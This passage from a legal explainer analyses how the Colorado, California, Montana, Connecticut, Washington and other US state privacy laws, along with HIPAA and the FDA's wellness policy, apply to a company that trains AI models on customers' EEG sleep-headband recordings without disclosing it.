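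The company in the example specified sleep reports and account management as its purposes. A model that only made the sleep reports more accurate might be compatible with those purposes. A general-purpose brain foundation model goes well beyond them, and an average customer in 2024 would probably not have expected their recordings to help build one. Removing names counts in the company's favour as a safeguard, but it doesn't make building a general-purpose model any more closely related to the specified purposes.

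The company's best defence is an exemption for internal research. The Act does not restrict a company's ability to conduct "internal research to improve, repair, or develop products, services, or technology". Read literally, this exemption overrides even the consent requirement for sensitive data, so it may matter more than the dispute over identification. The company would have to prove that its use of the recordings was necessary, reasonable and proportionate to the research. That would be difficult if it could have asked its customers for consent, and the research would look less "internal" if the company offered the finished model to business partners.

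The exemption is less useful for defending the company's failure to disclose the training. The Act separately requires a privacy notice that states why a company processes personal data. A company can disclose its research and still carry it out, so the exemption gives little reason to leave the training out of the notice. This omission is probably the clearest breach in the headband example, and it doesn't depend on whether neural data is sensitive.

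### Whether removing names is enough

The Act does not apply to de-identified data, but the company can't qualify just by deleting names and email addresses. The data must be such that nobody could reasonably use it to infer information about an identifiable person, or link it to that person or their device. The company must also meet three conditions:

- It takes reasonable measures to ensure that nobody can associate the data with an individual.
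- It publicly commits to keeping the data de-identified and not trying to re-identify it.
- It requires anyone who receives the data to follow the same rules, by contract.

The company in the example would probably not qualify for the exemption, because its policy contains no public commitment and it could still match the training copies to the originals in customers' accounts. The bill's finding that neural data always contains potentially identifying information makes the exemption harder to claim, although it doesn't change the legal test.

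The training copies might instead count as pseudonymous data if the company keeps the identifying information separate and under effective controls. The Act then exempts those copies from some individual rights, including the right to have data deleted. The company's other duties, such as those on consent and secondary use, still apply.

### Later amendments

Colorado has amended the Act several times since 2024 without resolving the question about identification. The National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes Amendments to Colorado Privacy Act* (2025) describes a bill that classified precise location data as sensitive. Collins gave Vermont lawmakers the same two Colorado definitions in *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (April 2026).

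The change most relevant to headbands is the Colorado General Assembly's *Privacy of Biometric Identifiers & Data* (2024), which took effect on 1 July 2025. Companies of any size must meet its disclosure and consent requirements before collecting a "biometric identifier". The term covers data from a person's biological characteristics that "can be processed" to identify that person uniquely. This is close to the "could be used" test that Kipp's amendment removed from the neural data bill.

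A customer could therefore argue that an EEG recording is a biometric identifier even if the company never uses it as one. The argument is plausible but uncertain. The law's main examples are fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and face maps, and *Colorado Leads With Privacy Law on Neural Data*, an article on Legal.io, says neural data is not biometric. The amendment would also help someone who bought a headband in 2026 more than it would help the customer in the example, whose recordings date from 2024.

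A new Colorado law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026). It covers technology used in "consequential decisions" about consumers. Training a model on sleep recordings would not normally involve such decisions.

### Enforcement

Only the attorney general and district attorneys can enforce the Act. Customers can complain to them but can't sue under the Act. According to a fiscal note from the Colorado General Assembly (2024), the Department of Law would handle complaints about neural data alongside its other consumer cases, within its available resources.

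A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice and carries a civil penalty of up to $20,000. Each affected consumer can count as a separate violation, so a case involving 1,000 customers could in theory lead to penalties of $20 million. Until the end of 2024, the authorities had to give a company 60 days to fix a violation if they thought it could be fixed. The training in the headband example began in 2025, so the company would have no right to that grace period.

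The Act doesn't mention deleting AI models, but the state's consumer protection law lets a court issue orders to stop a deceptive practice or to prevent a company from unjustly profiting from it. The attorney general could argue that a company that keeps a model trained on unlawfully used recordings is still profiting from the violation, and ask the court to order the model deleted. The company could reply that deletion is excessive if few of the recordings came from Colorado. The court might then order the company to retrain the model without the Colorado recordings.

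## California's rules on neural data

California extended its main privacy statute to brain recordings five months after Colorado extended its own. Senate Bill 1223, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 28 September 2024, applies whether or not the data is used to identify someone, so it clearly covers a headband's EEG recordings. But it gives customers a weaker right than Colorado's opt-in consent for sensitive data. California mostly lets people object to a use, and AI training may fall outside even that right. The company in the headband example faces more legal risk from California's general rules on personal information, which already applied to EEG before the bill.

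### What Senate Bill 1223 changed

The state legislature enacted the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) in 2018. Voters strengthened it in 2020 and created a regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, which now calls itself CalPrivacy. The CCPA gives extra protection to "sensitive personal information", such as genetic data and precise location. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1223* (2024) added neural data to that category. The bill defines neural data as information "generated by measuring the activity of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system", excluding anything inferred from non-neural information. The change took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025).

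The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1223 (Becker)* (2024) explains that without the exclusion, almost any measurement of a person could have counted as sensitive, because all human behaviour results from activity in the nervous system. TechNet, the trade group that had sought changes to Colorado's bill, similarly warned on behalf of an industry coalition that records of how someone moves a mouse could become neural data, because nerves in the hand carry out the movement. It wanted the bill to cover only direct measurements of brain activity. Lawmakers kept the peripheral nervous system in the definition, but the exclusion addresses much of TechNet's objection.

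The committee's analysis treats EEG data as neural even though EEG measures neurons only indirectly. It classes pupil dilation, movement and breathing rate as non-neural, so a sleep headband collects both kinds of data. Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2024) notes that excluding non-neural data makes California's definition narrower than Colorado's and leaves out many fitness trackers. Under California's definition, a headband that estimates sleep stages from EEG collects neural data, but a watch that estimates the same stages from wrist movements does not.

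The Neurorights Foundation sponsored the bill, and the American Academy of Neurology and the California Medical Association supported it. Its author, Senator Josh Becker, said he feared databases of "millions of brain scans" that companies might use to judge people's health or identify them. Mahoney (2024) recommended in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation* that the privacy agency support the bill, partly because brain measurements might eventually reveal people's emotions. The Senate had already passed the bill 38 to 0.

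### The right to limit, and its exceptions

The main right attached to sensitive information is the *right to limit*, which lets a customer tell a business to use the information only for what an average customer would expect the product to need and for a short list of other purposes. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), the business must comply within 15 business days. It must then wait at least a year before asking the customer to reconsider.

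Because this right is an opt-out, it is of little use to someone who doesn't know about the training. The customer in the headband example had no reason to make a request until autumn 2026, when the company had already been training models on their recordings for about eighteen months. A request then would stop further use of the recordings, but the regulations on the right to limit don't require the company to undo its earlier use.

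The right also doesn't apply to sensitive information that a business collects or processes "without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a consumer", an exception that might cover AI training completely. The regulations give the example of a website that uses visitors' health-related searches only to find articles for them. An EEG headband company could argue that its training is similar, because the first stage of training a foundation model doesn't involve drawing conclusions about any customer.

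The customer could reply that the company collected the recordings to report on the customer's sleep, which means inferring something about the customer. The regulations refer to "collection or processing" but don't cover cases where the two have different purposes. The company's reading is probably better for the first stage of training, since each use of information is generally assessed separately under the regulations. That reading is much weaker if the company then trains the model to estimate customers' age or detect illness from the same recordings.

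Another exception allows a business to use sensitive information to "improve, upgrade, or enhance" its own service or device. This would cover a model that only made the sleep reports more accurate. A general-purpose model that the company offers to researchers and business partners is harder to describe as an upgrade to the headband.

If neither exception applies, the opt-out works almost like an opt-in. A business that uses sensitive information for purposes outside the list must post a notice of the right to limit. If it collects the information through a connected device, it must ensure that the customer will see the notice by the time collection starts. If it collects information while the notice is missing, it needs the customer's consent to use that information for unlisted purposes. The company in the example never told customers about the training and presumably posted no such notice,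 so it would have needed their consent. It could object that the recordings date from 2024, before neural data became a sensitive category, but that argument wouldn't help with recordings made in 2025 or 2026.

### Duties that don't depend on a request

The exception for data used without inferring characteristics about a consumer removes only the consumer's right to limit how that data is used. Under the CCPA's text, as reproduced by Proteus Cyber, the data is still personal information for all other sections of the Act. Several of those sections apply whether or not a customer complains.

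The most important rule concerns reasonable expectations. A business may use or keep personal information only as far as is reasonably necessary and proportionate for a purpose the customer would reasonably expect, or for "another disclosed purpose" compatible with the context of collection. Anything else requires consent. A customer's reasonable expectations depend on factors such as their relationship with the business, the type of information and how clearly the business explained its plans. As an example of a weak link between purposes, the regulations describe a cloud storage company that uses customers' files to develop an unrelated facial recognition service.

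A brain foundation model is more closely related to sleep reports than facial recognition is to file storage. The company could also point out that the CCPA lists "internal research for technological development and demonstration" as a business purpose, which counts towards compatibility. Similar wording in Colorado's statute creates an exemption from its duties, but in California internal research is only one factor, and it helps only if the business has disclosed that purpose. The company in the example disclosed nothing about training, so it would have to show that customers in 2024 expected it anyway. The undisclosed training is probably the clearest breach in the example. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the basic rule as existing law in July 2024, so the rule covers the training from the start.

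A business must also give customers a *notice at collection*. Before or when it collects personal information, it must tell them what categories it will collect, why, how long it will keep them and whether it will sell them. In the example, the company might not have planned any training in 2024, so the notice may have been accurate when the customer received it. But a business that later wants to use the information for an incompatible purpose must issue a new notice and get consent, and the company didn't issue a new notice before it started training. For people who bought a headband after training began, the notice was already incomplete when they received it.

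The newest duty is the *risk assessment*, which a business has had to complete since 1 January 2026 before it starts processing sensitive personal information, according to CalPrivacy's *Things to Know Before 2026 CCPA Updates Take Effect*. The business must weigh the risks to customers' privacy against the benefits to everyone involved, and the stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing when the risks outweigh the benefits. The business must also record what it has told customers about the processing and describe its purpose specifically. Under the regulations, "to improve our services" is too generic, though the phrase is common in privacy policies and a headband company might well have relied on it.

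The company in the example probably hasn't missed a deadline yet. Businesses have until 31 December 2027 to assess processing that began before 2026 and continued afterwards. An earlier deadline could apply if each new version of the model counted as a new activity, but the regulations don't address retraining directly. By 1 April 2028, an executive must confirm to the agency, under penalty of perjury, that the business has done its assessments for 2026 and 2027. The agency or the attorney general can ask for the full report at any time, and the business then has 30 days to provide it.

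### Whether Interaxon is large enough

None of these duties apply to a business that is too small. The CCPA covers a for-profit company that does business in California, wherever it is based, if it meets at least one of three tests:

- Its gross revenue in the previous year was above $25 million, a figure that the state adjusts for inflation.
- It buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year.
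- It earns at least half of its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

Glassman reports in *California's Privacy Landscape Evolves* that the agency has since raised the monetary threshold. The second test differs from Colorado's, which counts everyone whose data a company processes. In California, a headband maker could have a million customers and still not meet the test if it kept their data to itself. "Sharing" here means only passing on data for advertising that follows people across different companies' websites. Visitors to the headband maker's website could therefore count towards the 100,000 if the site used ordinary advertising trackers, even if no brain data left the company.

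Whether the law covers Interaxon probably depends on the revenue test, but press accounts of the case don't report the company's revenue. At an assumed average price of $400, a company would need to sell about 62,500 headbands a year to reach $25 million, or fewer if many customers also paid for a subscription. The statute doesn't limit this figure to California sales, so an established brand that sells worldwide could plausibly reach it, though many start-ups wouldn't. Davis Wright Tremaine considers it unclear how far state privacy laws apply to neurotechnology companies.

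### What removing names achieves

California's test for "deidentified" information is almost the same as Colorado's, and the company in the example fails it for the same reasons. It made no public promise not to re-identify the recordings, and it could still match them to customers' accounts.

The company could add the promise to its amended policy, which would meet one condition from then on. It would still need a real barrier between the training copies and the customer accounts, and would have to show that the signal and timestamps didn't identify people by themselves.

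The test also affects the right to deletion. A business can answer a deletion request by erasing the information or by de-identifying it and keeping it. If a customer asks a headband company to delete a year of recordings, the company might remove the customer's name and keep the recordings. It wouldn't have complied if the remaining data could still be linked to the customer.

### Personal information inside an AI model

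Assembly Bill 1008 took effect on the same day as the neural data bill and may give customers a claim on the model itself. It clarifies that personal information can exist in different formats, including, according to IAPP's *New laws in California look to the future of privacy and AI*, AI systems "that are capable of outputting personal information". The version before the Senate in July 2024 was broader. The committee analysis of Senate Bill 1223 describes that version as covering a neural network's weights and does not mention what the model could produce.

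The final wording clearly covers a chatbot that can output someone's home address. It is less clear whether it covers a brain foundation model, because the known leaks mostly affect people whose recordings were run through a finished model, not those whose recordings trained it. A customer would probably have to show that the model could reproduce information about their own sleep, and nobody has demonstrated this for Interaxon's model.

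If a customer could show that a trained model contains their personal information, a deletion request might cover the model as well as the stored files. Removing one person's influence from a trained model is difficult. One defence would be that the right to deletion covers information a business has collected from the consumer, while the company produced the model's weights itself. The customer could answer that the bill exists because information can survive a change of format.

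The other defence is that complying would take disproportionate effort. Under the regulations, this defence applies when the time and resources needed significantly outweigh the likely effect of a refusal on the consumer. Retraining an entire model for one person might well qualify. The defence would be weaker if thousands of customers made the same request, or if the company was already about to train a new version and could leave the recordings out. A business that never set up adequate procedures for such requests can't use this defence.

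California's *SB 44* proposed requiring makers of brain-computer interfaces to delete neural data once they had fulfilled the purpose of collecting it, even if the consumer hadn't requested deletion. The bill defined such an interface as a system for "direct communication and control" between a brain and an external device, which may not cover a headband that only records sleep.

### Medical confidentiality and wellness apps

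California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act mainly governs doctors, hospitals and health insurers, but it also treats some consumer software and devices designed to hold medical information as healthcare providers. Davis Wright Tremaine states that the law applies to consumer neurotechnology devices and allows individuals to sue. If that is right, customers could sue over undisclosed AI training, which the CCPA doesn't let them do.

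The claim seems too broad to cover every headband, since the result should depend on what the product does and how the company markets it. An app that stores a user's epilepsy diagnosis or offers to help manage insomnia has a fairly strong connection to medical care, but a nightly score for deep sleep has a much weaker one. Meditation apps could also come under the law's provisions on digital mental health services if they market themselves as such services, though advertising relaxation is probably not enough. The sleep headband in the example is therefore a doubtful case, which could depend as much on the company's advertising as on the EEG.

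### Who can bring a case

CalPrivacy and the attorney general both enforce the CCPA. The agency can fine a business through administrative proceedings, and the attorney general can sue for civil penalties. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 947 (Gabriel)* states that the agency has five years from the date of a violation to bring an action, so it could bring one until spring 2030 over training that began in spring 2025. Customers can send the agency a sworn complaint, but they can sue under the CCPA only over certain data breaches.

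The statute originally set penalties at up to $2,500 per violation and $7,500 per intentional violation, and Glassman reports that the agency has raised them. If each customer counted as one violation, a case involving 1,000 Californians could in theory cost a company about $2.5 million, or $7.5 million if the violations were intentional. The equivalent maximum in Colorado is $20 million. BakerHostetler's *California Privacy in 2026* (2026) describes increased enforcement by both authorities.

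A fine would leave the trained model in place, but the attorney general could ask a court to order its deletion, as in Colorado. Assembly Bill 1008 would strengthen the case for deletion if the model could output personal information, because keeping the model would then mean retaining that information. The rule on reasonable expectations applies to retention as well as use.

### Brain monitoring at work

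On 30 September 2026, Newsom signed a separate law on brain data in the workplace, Assembly Bill 1883. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), prohibits employers from using AI-based surveillance tools on employees to recognise or predict a person's emotional state or to collect neural data, defined as in Senate Bill 1223. "Employer" includes state and local government and companies that hire through labour contractors. The text gives no start date, so the law should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California laws, as the law firm Wiley explains in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

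The law has an exception for aircraft development and for defence, space and national security work, but only where federal law or a binding federal contract makes the surveillance tool reasonably necessary. Under a potentially much wider clause, the prohibition does not stop an employer from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety". Read literally, this clause would let a haulage company monitor drivers' EEG for drowsiness, one of the more obvious reasons to measure brain activity at work. But it might be meant only to confirm that ordinary safety tools, such as cameras, remain legal. The wording better supports the literal reading, but that reading would create a large exception to the ban.

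Lawmakers narrowed the bill considerably before passing it. The California Assembly's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026) describes a version from May that also restricted facial recognition and inferences from the way people walk. According to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, Senate amendments removed employees' right to sue. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $500 per violation.

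Labour unions were the bill's main supporters, and the hospital association opposed it as part of a coalition. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* that union leaders pressed Newsom to sign eight AI bills and told him his decision would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed only some of them. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state's labour federation, praised this bill and three others for limiting surveillance and keeping humans in charge of AI at work (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). The Senate passed the bill 29 to 9 (LegiScan, *CA AB1883*, 2026), and the Assembly approved the final version 56 to 8.

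The law doesn't protect the customer in the headband example, because the company that sold the headband is not their employer. It would apply if an employer gave the same headband to its staff and used AI to analyse their brain activity, unless the safety clause allowed it.

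## Montana, Connecticut and Washington State

Colorado and California protect brain recordings by naming them in their general consumer privacy laws. Connecticut did the same but removed the size threshold, while Montana put brain data in its genetic privacy law. Washington's health privacy law doesn't mention neural data, but it would probably help the customer in the headband example more than Connecticut's or Montana's law would. It is also the only one of the three that lets customers sue.

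### Montana's genetic privacy law

Montana's Senate Bill 163 became law on 2 May 2025, after the governor let ten days pass without signing or vetoing it, according to Cooley's *Montana on the Brain* (2025). It took effect on 1 October 2025. Lawmakers mostly inserted the words "or neurotechnology data" into the state's existing Genetic Information Privacy Act, which governs companies that sell DNA tests.

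Montana's *SB 163* (2025) defines neurotechnology data as information that is captured by neurotechnology devices, comes from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system, or is otherwise associated with neural activity. An EEG recording from a headband clearly qualifies. Like California's definition, Montana's excludes physical effects such as breathing rate.

The bill requires several kinds of consent:

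- Initial express consent to collect, use or disclose the data, based on a clear description of how the company will use and share it.
- Separate express consent for any use "beyond the primary purpose" of the product and its "inherent contextual uses".
- Separate express consent to give the data to a third party, which the company must name.
- Informed express consent to give the data to third parties for research.
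- Express consent to sell the data or use it for marketing.

The rule on uses beyond the primary purpose matters most for AI training. A sleep headband's primary purpose is to report on sleep, so a company would need separate consent to train a general-purpose brain foundation model on its recordings. The company might call a small improvement to its sleep scoring an inherent contextual use, a phrase the Act doesn't define. But it couldn't argue, as it could in Colorado, that training was "compatible" with sleep reports, and the bill contains no exemption for internal product research.

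However, an apparent drafting oversight may mean the law does not apply to headband makers at all. The consent rules bind an "entity", which the Act defines as an organisation that sells genetic tests to consumers or "collects, uses, or analyzes genetic data". Lawmakers added definitions of neurotechnology and neurotechnology data but did not change the definition of "entity". Read literally, the consent rules protect brain recordings only when the company holding them also handles genetic data. The definition of "express consent" also still mentions only genetic data, and consent forms for clinical trials must warn about whole genome sequencing even if the trial collects only brain data.

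A customer could reply that the definitions apply "unless the context clearly indicates otherwise". The bill's title refers to protections for neurotechnology data, and its findings repeat Colorado's complaint that consumer neurotechnology is unregulated, yet the literal reading would leave nearly all of it unregulated. Montana's general rules for interpreting statutes help both sides, because judges must give effect to every provision where possible but may not insert what lawmakers left out. Perkins Coie's *Don't Mind If I Do* treats the law as creating new duties for neurotechnology companies, which is almost certainly what lawmakers intended. Even so, a headband company would have a serious defence until the legislature amends the definition.

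If the law does cover the company in the example, removing names from the recordings wouldn't help much. The Act's exemption for de-identified data covers only genetic data that a company obtained from someone else for research. The company would instead have to argue that a nameless recording is no longer "the consumer's" data, which is difficult while it can still match the recording to an account. It would therefore have needed separate consent for the model versions it trained from October 2025 onwards.

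Another rule could affect a Canadian company in particular. If a company collects Montana residents' neurotechnology data in the state, it needs their consent to transfer or store that data outside the United States. The Act doesn't use the word "entity" in this rule, so the rule might apply to a headband maker even if the others don't. The attorney general enforces the Act.

### Connecticut's sensitive data rules

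Connecticut's Senate Bill 1295, enacted as *Public Act No. 25-113* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2025), made neural data a kind of sensitive data under the state's general privacy law from 1 July 2026. The act defines neural data as information "generated by measuring the activity of an individual's central nervous system", which means the brain and spinal cord. This covers EEG recordings, including those from headbands, but probably not data from a wristband that reads electrical signals from the muscles, such as Meta's Neural Band. *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (Solove, 2026) criticises definitions of this kind as too narrow.

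The Act's coverage matters more to headband makers. Until July 2026, the law generally applied only to companies that processed the data of at least 100,000 Connecticut consumers a year. The threshold is now 35,000, and the law also covers companies of any size that process consumers' sensitive data for more than completing payments. A headband start-up with a few dozen Connecticut customers would therefore have to comply, even though it could avoid Colorado's law. Universities and non-profit organisations remain exempt.

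As in Colorado, a company must get opt-in consent before it processes sensitive data. The processing must also be reasonably necessary for its stated purpose. Customers can withdraw their consent, and the company must then stop processing their data within 15 days. The company in the example never asked for consent to train a model, so from July 2026 it lacked the consent required to train on Connecticut customers' recordings.

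The earlier training is harder to challenge because the previous version of Connecticut's privacy law, with its size thresholds, probably excluded most headband makers. That version already required consent for purposes incompatible with those a company had disclosed. The current version keeps this rule and lists factors similar to Colorado's. It originally applied the rule only to a "material" new purpose, but the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-64* (2026) removed that word from 1 October 2026, so a company can no longer argue that a new purpose is too minor to count. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time's the Charm* describes the 2026 changes to the privacy law as less significant than earlier revisions.

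As in Colorado, the company's best defence is an exemption for internal research to develop or improve products and technology. Connecticut's version covers only data that a company collects, uses or keeps "for internal use". A model that only the company's engineers used would fit that description better than one it offered to business partners. The exemption also doesn't explain why the company left the training out of its privacy notice, which must state the purposes for which it processes personal data.

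Removing names wouldn't exempt the recordings, because Connecticut's test for de-identified data is the same as Colorado's, which the company fails.

Connecticut also requires a company that makes a material, retroactive change to its privacy policy to notify affected customers and give them a reasonable opportunity to withdraw consent to materially different uses of data it already holds. In the example, the company couldn't just post its amended policy in autumn 2026 and continue training on the 2024 recordings. Even if it gave customers this opportunity, it would still have needed their consent before training. The attorney general enforces the law, and customers can't sue under it.

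### Whether a brain foundation model is a large language model

Senate Bill 1295 also requires every privacy notice to state whether the company collects, uses or sells personal data "for the purpose of training large language models". BCLP's *Connecticut Quietly Adds AI Disclosure Mandate to Consumer Privacy Law* describes the duty as broadly applicable, although it had received little attention. The phrase probably doesn't cover brain foundation models, though that disclosure would be useful to headband customers.

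The case for including EEG models is that LaBraM was trained to predict hidden codes, much as some language models are trained to predict hidden words in a text. Emotiv's name for its system, the "Large Brain Model", also suggests the comparison.

But the privacy law doesn't define "large language model", so a court would probably give the words their ordinary meaning, a model trained on large amounts of text to process or produce language. The codes in a brain model represent patterns of voltage, not language, even though the training method is similar. Lawmakers could have written "artificial intelligence" if they had wanted to cover every kind of model.

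The company would, however, have to make a disclosure if it used personal data to train a large language model. For example, it might train one on recordings paired with written sleep reports, so that the model could describe a customer's night in words, or on what customers typed into the app about their sleep.

The required statement could mislead customers of a company that trains an ordinary brain foundation model. The company could truthfully write that it doesn't use personal data to train large language models, and many customers would conclude that it doesn't train AI on their recordings at all. The general duty to disclose purposes should prevent this, because the company would still have to mention the brain model elsewhere in the notice. But that duty existed before the bill, so the new statement adds little for headband customers.

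### Washington's health data law

Washington passed the My Health My Data Act in 2023, after the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Lawmakers wanted to protect people seeking reproductive or gender-affirming care, but they wrote the Act in much broader terms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) called it "arguably the furthest reaching consumer privacy law" that any US state had enacted.

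The Act protects *consumer health data*, which the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.373.010* (2023) defines as personal information that can reasonably be linked to a consumer and "identifies the consumer's past, present, or future physical or mental health status". The listed examples include bodily functions, vital signs, measurements of them, and health information that a company infers from other data.

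The customer has the better argument that the Act covers a recording of an ordinary night's sleep, though no court appears to have decided the point for EEG. Health *status* is a broader term than Colorado's health "condition or diagnosis", because even a person with no illness has a health status, and sleep is a bodily function that the headband is made to measure. Davis Wright Tremaine states that the Act applies to consumer neurotechnology devices. A company could argue that an ordinary night's sleep identifies nothing about a person's health, but that argument is stronger under Colorado's narrower wording.

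EEG recordings could also be covered as biometric data, which counts as consumer health data. According to CCIA's *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023), the term covers measurements of physiological characteristics that identify a consumer, alone or in combination with other data. The definition doesn't depend on whether the company intends to use the data for identification, which is the disputed point in Colorado. A customer would still have to show that their recordings identified them, and the experiments on EEG identification make that plausible but not certain.

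A company may collect consumer health data only if the consumer has consented to collection for a specified purpose or the company needs the data to provide a product or service the consumer has requested. Terms.Law's *Washington My Health My Data Act* notes that sharing the data requires separate consent. "Collect" also covers keeping and processing data, so training a model on old recordings counts as collecting them.

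In the example, the company needed the recordings to produce the sleep reports the customer had requested, so it could collect them for that purpose without further consent. It didn't need a brain foundation model to produce the reports, so the training required consent, which the company never asked for. Unlike Colorado and Connecticut, Washington has no general exemption for internal product research. A company must also disclose any new purpose and get consent before using the data for it, so amending the policy afterwards doesn't make the earlier training lawful. Washington's test for de-identified data is similar to Connecticut's, and the company fails it too.

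The Act also requires a separate privacy policy for consumer health data, linked prominently from the company's homepage. If any of the 15 companies that *Science* found without a policy on brain recordings sell headsets in Washington, they probably break this rule whether or not they train AI.

Washington's My Health My Data Act applies to companies regardless of how many customers or how much revenue they have. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *State General Privacy Law Tracker*, it covers companies that do business in Washington or target consumers there, and small businesses only got a later starting date, 30 June 2024 instead of 31 March. The Act also protects people who live elsewhere if a company collects their data in Washington. Because collecting includes processing under the Act, a company that sells EEG headbands in Washington and processes recordings at a data centre there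 might owe the same duties to customers in every state.

A violation of Washington's My Health My Data Act automatically counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which the attorney general and private individuals can enforce, according to IRMI's *Washington My Health My Data Act Definitions*. A customer who sues must still show that the violation injured their "business or property", and distress over lost privacy isn't enough. Their best argument might be that they wouldn't have bought the EEG headband, or would have paid less for it, if they had known that the company would train AI on their recordings.

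The damages for one headband would be small, although a court can triple them up to a limit and order the company to pay the customer's legal fees. A class action would be a greater threat. Customers can also ask the court to prohibit further violations. That could stop the company from training on their recordings again, but a court is less certain to order the company to delete a model it has already trained.

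### Which law helps the customer most

Of the three laws, Washington's protects the customer most. It was in force throughout the training, applies to companies of any size and has no exemption for internal product research. The customer can also sue without waiting for the attorney general to act. The law's main weakness is that it doesn't name neural data, so the company could contest whether a sleep recording identifies someone's health status.

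Connecticut's law is clearer on that point and would be the better one for the customer if a court decided that ordinary sleep EEG wasn't health data. But its neural data rules cover only the last few months of training in the example, and the company could rely on the research exemption. Montana's rule on new uses is stricter than Connecticut's, but its law ranks last because it may not apply to the company.

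### Other states in 2026

Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* counted five states with neural data laws: Colorado, California, Montana, Connecticut and Vermont. Delaware became the sixth when its governor signed House Bills 380 and 381 on 2 September 2026.

Delaware's laws take effect on 1 January 2027 and require opt-in consent to process neural data, according to *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (Delaware News, 2026). They apply to companies that handle the data of 10,000 consumers. Connecticut has no threshold for sensitive data and Washington has none for health data, although the press release describes Delaware's threshold as the lowest in the nation. The laws take effect too late to cover the training in the headband example, but they could affect whether the company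 may keep using the recordings in 2027.

Vermont's House Bill 814 became law on 18 May 2026, according to BillSponsor's *Vermont House Bill 814*. The Vermont Legislature's *H.814* (2026) recognises rights to "mental and neural data privacy", freedom of thought and protection from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity. The law would do little for someone who buys an EEG headband because, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, it doesn't explain how people can exercise these rights or what companies must do, and it provides no means of enforcement.

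Vermont also passed a general consumer privacy law in June 2026 that requires disclosure of AI training, according to Koley Jessen's *Vermont Becomes 24th State to Enact Comprehensive Consumer Privacy Law*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2028, and only the attorney general can enforce it.

Other proposals were pending early in the year. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) describes a Virginia bill, HB 654, that would add neural data to the state's definition of biometric data. The bill could recreate Colorado's dispute over whether the law protects recordings that nobody uses for identification. Pluribus News' later count of five states did not include Virginia.

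The table compares the three main laws.

| | Montana | Connecticut | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 October 2025 | 1 July 2026 for neural data | 31 March 2024; 30 June 2024 for small businesses |
| Protected data | Data from the central or peripheral nervous system, excluding physical effects such as breathing rate | Data from the central nervous system | Data that identifies physical or mental health status |
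| Consent rule | Initial consent, plus separate consent for uses beyond the product's primary purpose | Opt-in for sensitive data; consent for incompatible new purposes | Consent for anything the requested product doesn't need |
| De-identification exemption | Genetic data only | Yes, with safeguards and a public commitment | Yes, with safeguards and a public commitment |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general and customers |

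## US federal law

The United States has no general federal privacy statute, and the federal rules on medical privacy and medical devices usually don't cover consumer EEG headbands. In a state without a law like Washington's, a headband customer depends mainly on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive practices in almost any industry. That power covers undisclosed AI training, but the FTC has to argue each case from general principles and can rarely fine a company for a first violation.

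### Why health privacy law doesn't apply

Whether the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects health information depends on who holds it. HIPAA's privacy rules bind health plans, most healthcare providers and the clearinghouses that process their billing data. They also bind "business associates", the companies that handle patient information for those organisations. The rules do not normally bind a company that sells an EEG headband directly to a customer.

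*Health App Use Scenarios & HIPAA* (2016), from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), gives examples of when HIPAA applies to app developers. An app developer stays outside HIPAA even if a doctor recommends the app and the patient uses it to send the doctor a report, because the doctor hasn't hired the developer. If the doctor pays the developer to monitor patients remotely, HIPAA applies. If a developer runs one version of an app for a health plan and sells another to the public, HIPAA covers only the health plan's version, as long as the developer keeps the two sets of data apart.

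If someone made two similar EEG recordings, one for a hospital's sleep programme and one with a headband bought online, HIPAA would protect only the first.

HIPAA wouldn't necessarily prevent AI training either, because hospitals can use de-identified records without asking patients. But one standard way to de-identify a record is to remove 18 types of identifier, including device serial numbers and most dates. The company in the headband example removed only names and email addresses, so it wouldn't meet that standard.

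### The wellness-device policy

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and whether a product counts as one depends largely on what its maker claims it is for. Under its *General Wellness* (2026) policy, revised on 6 January 2026, FDA does not apply its device requirements to low-risk products that their makers intend only for general wellness. Wellness uses include sleep tracking, relaxation and better concentration, which are the main selling points of consumer EEG headbands.

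The app and the headband avoid FDA review for different reasons. Congress excluded purely wellness software from the legal definition of a medical device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026). Wellness hardware may still meet that definition, but the FDA chooses not to enforce its device requirements.

The revised policy gives blood pressure, blood oxygen, blood glucose and heart rate variability as examples of what a wellness product can measure. EEG isn't among the examples, but a headband that passively records voltage appears to meet the policy's conditions. A headband that stimulated the brain electrically would not, since the FDA considers a neurostimulation product sold to improve memory too risky for the policy.

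A wellness company can't refer to specific diseases in its marketing or claim clinical accuracy. It also can't display values that mimic clinical ones unless it has validated them, which might affect headbands that report the same sleep stages as a sleep clinic. It can suggest that a customer see a health professional, as long as it doesn't name a disease or call the result abnormal. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) questions how a company could word such a message.

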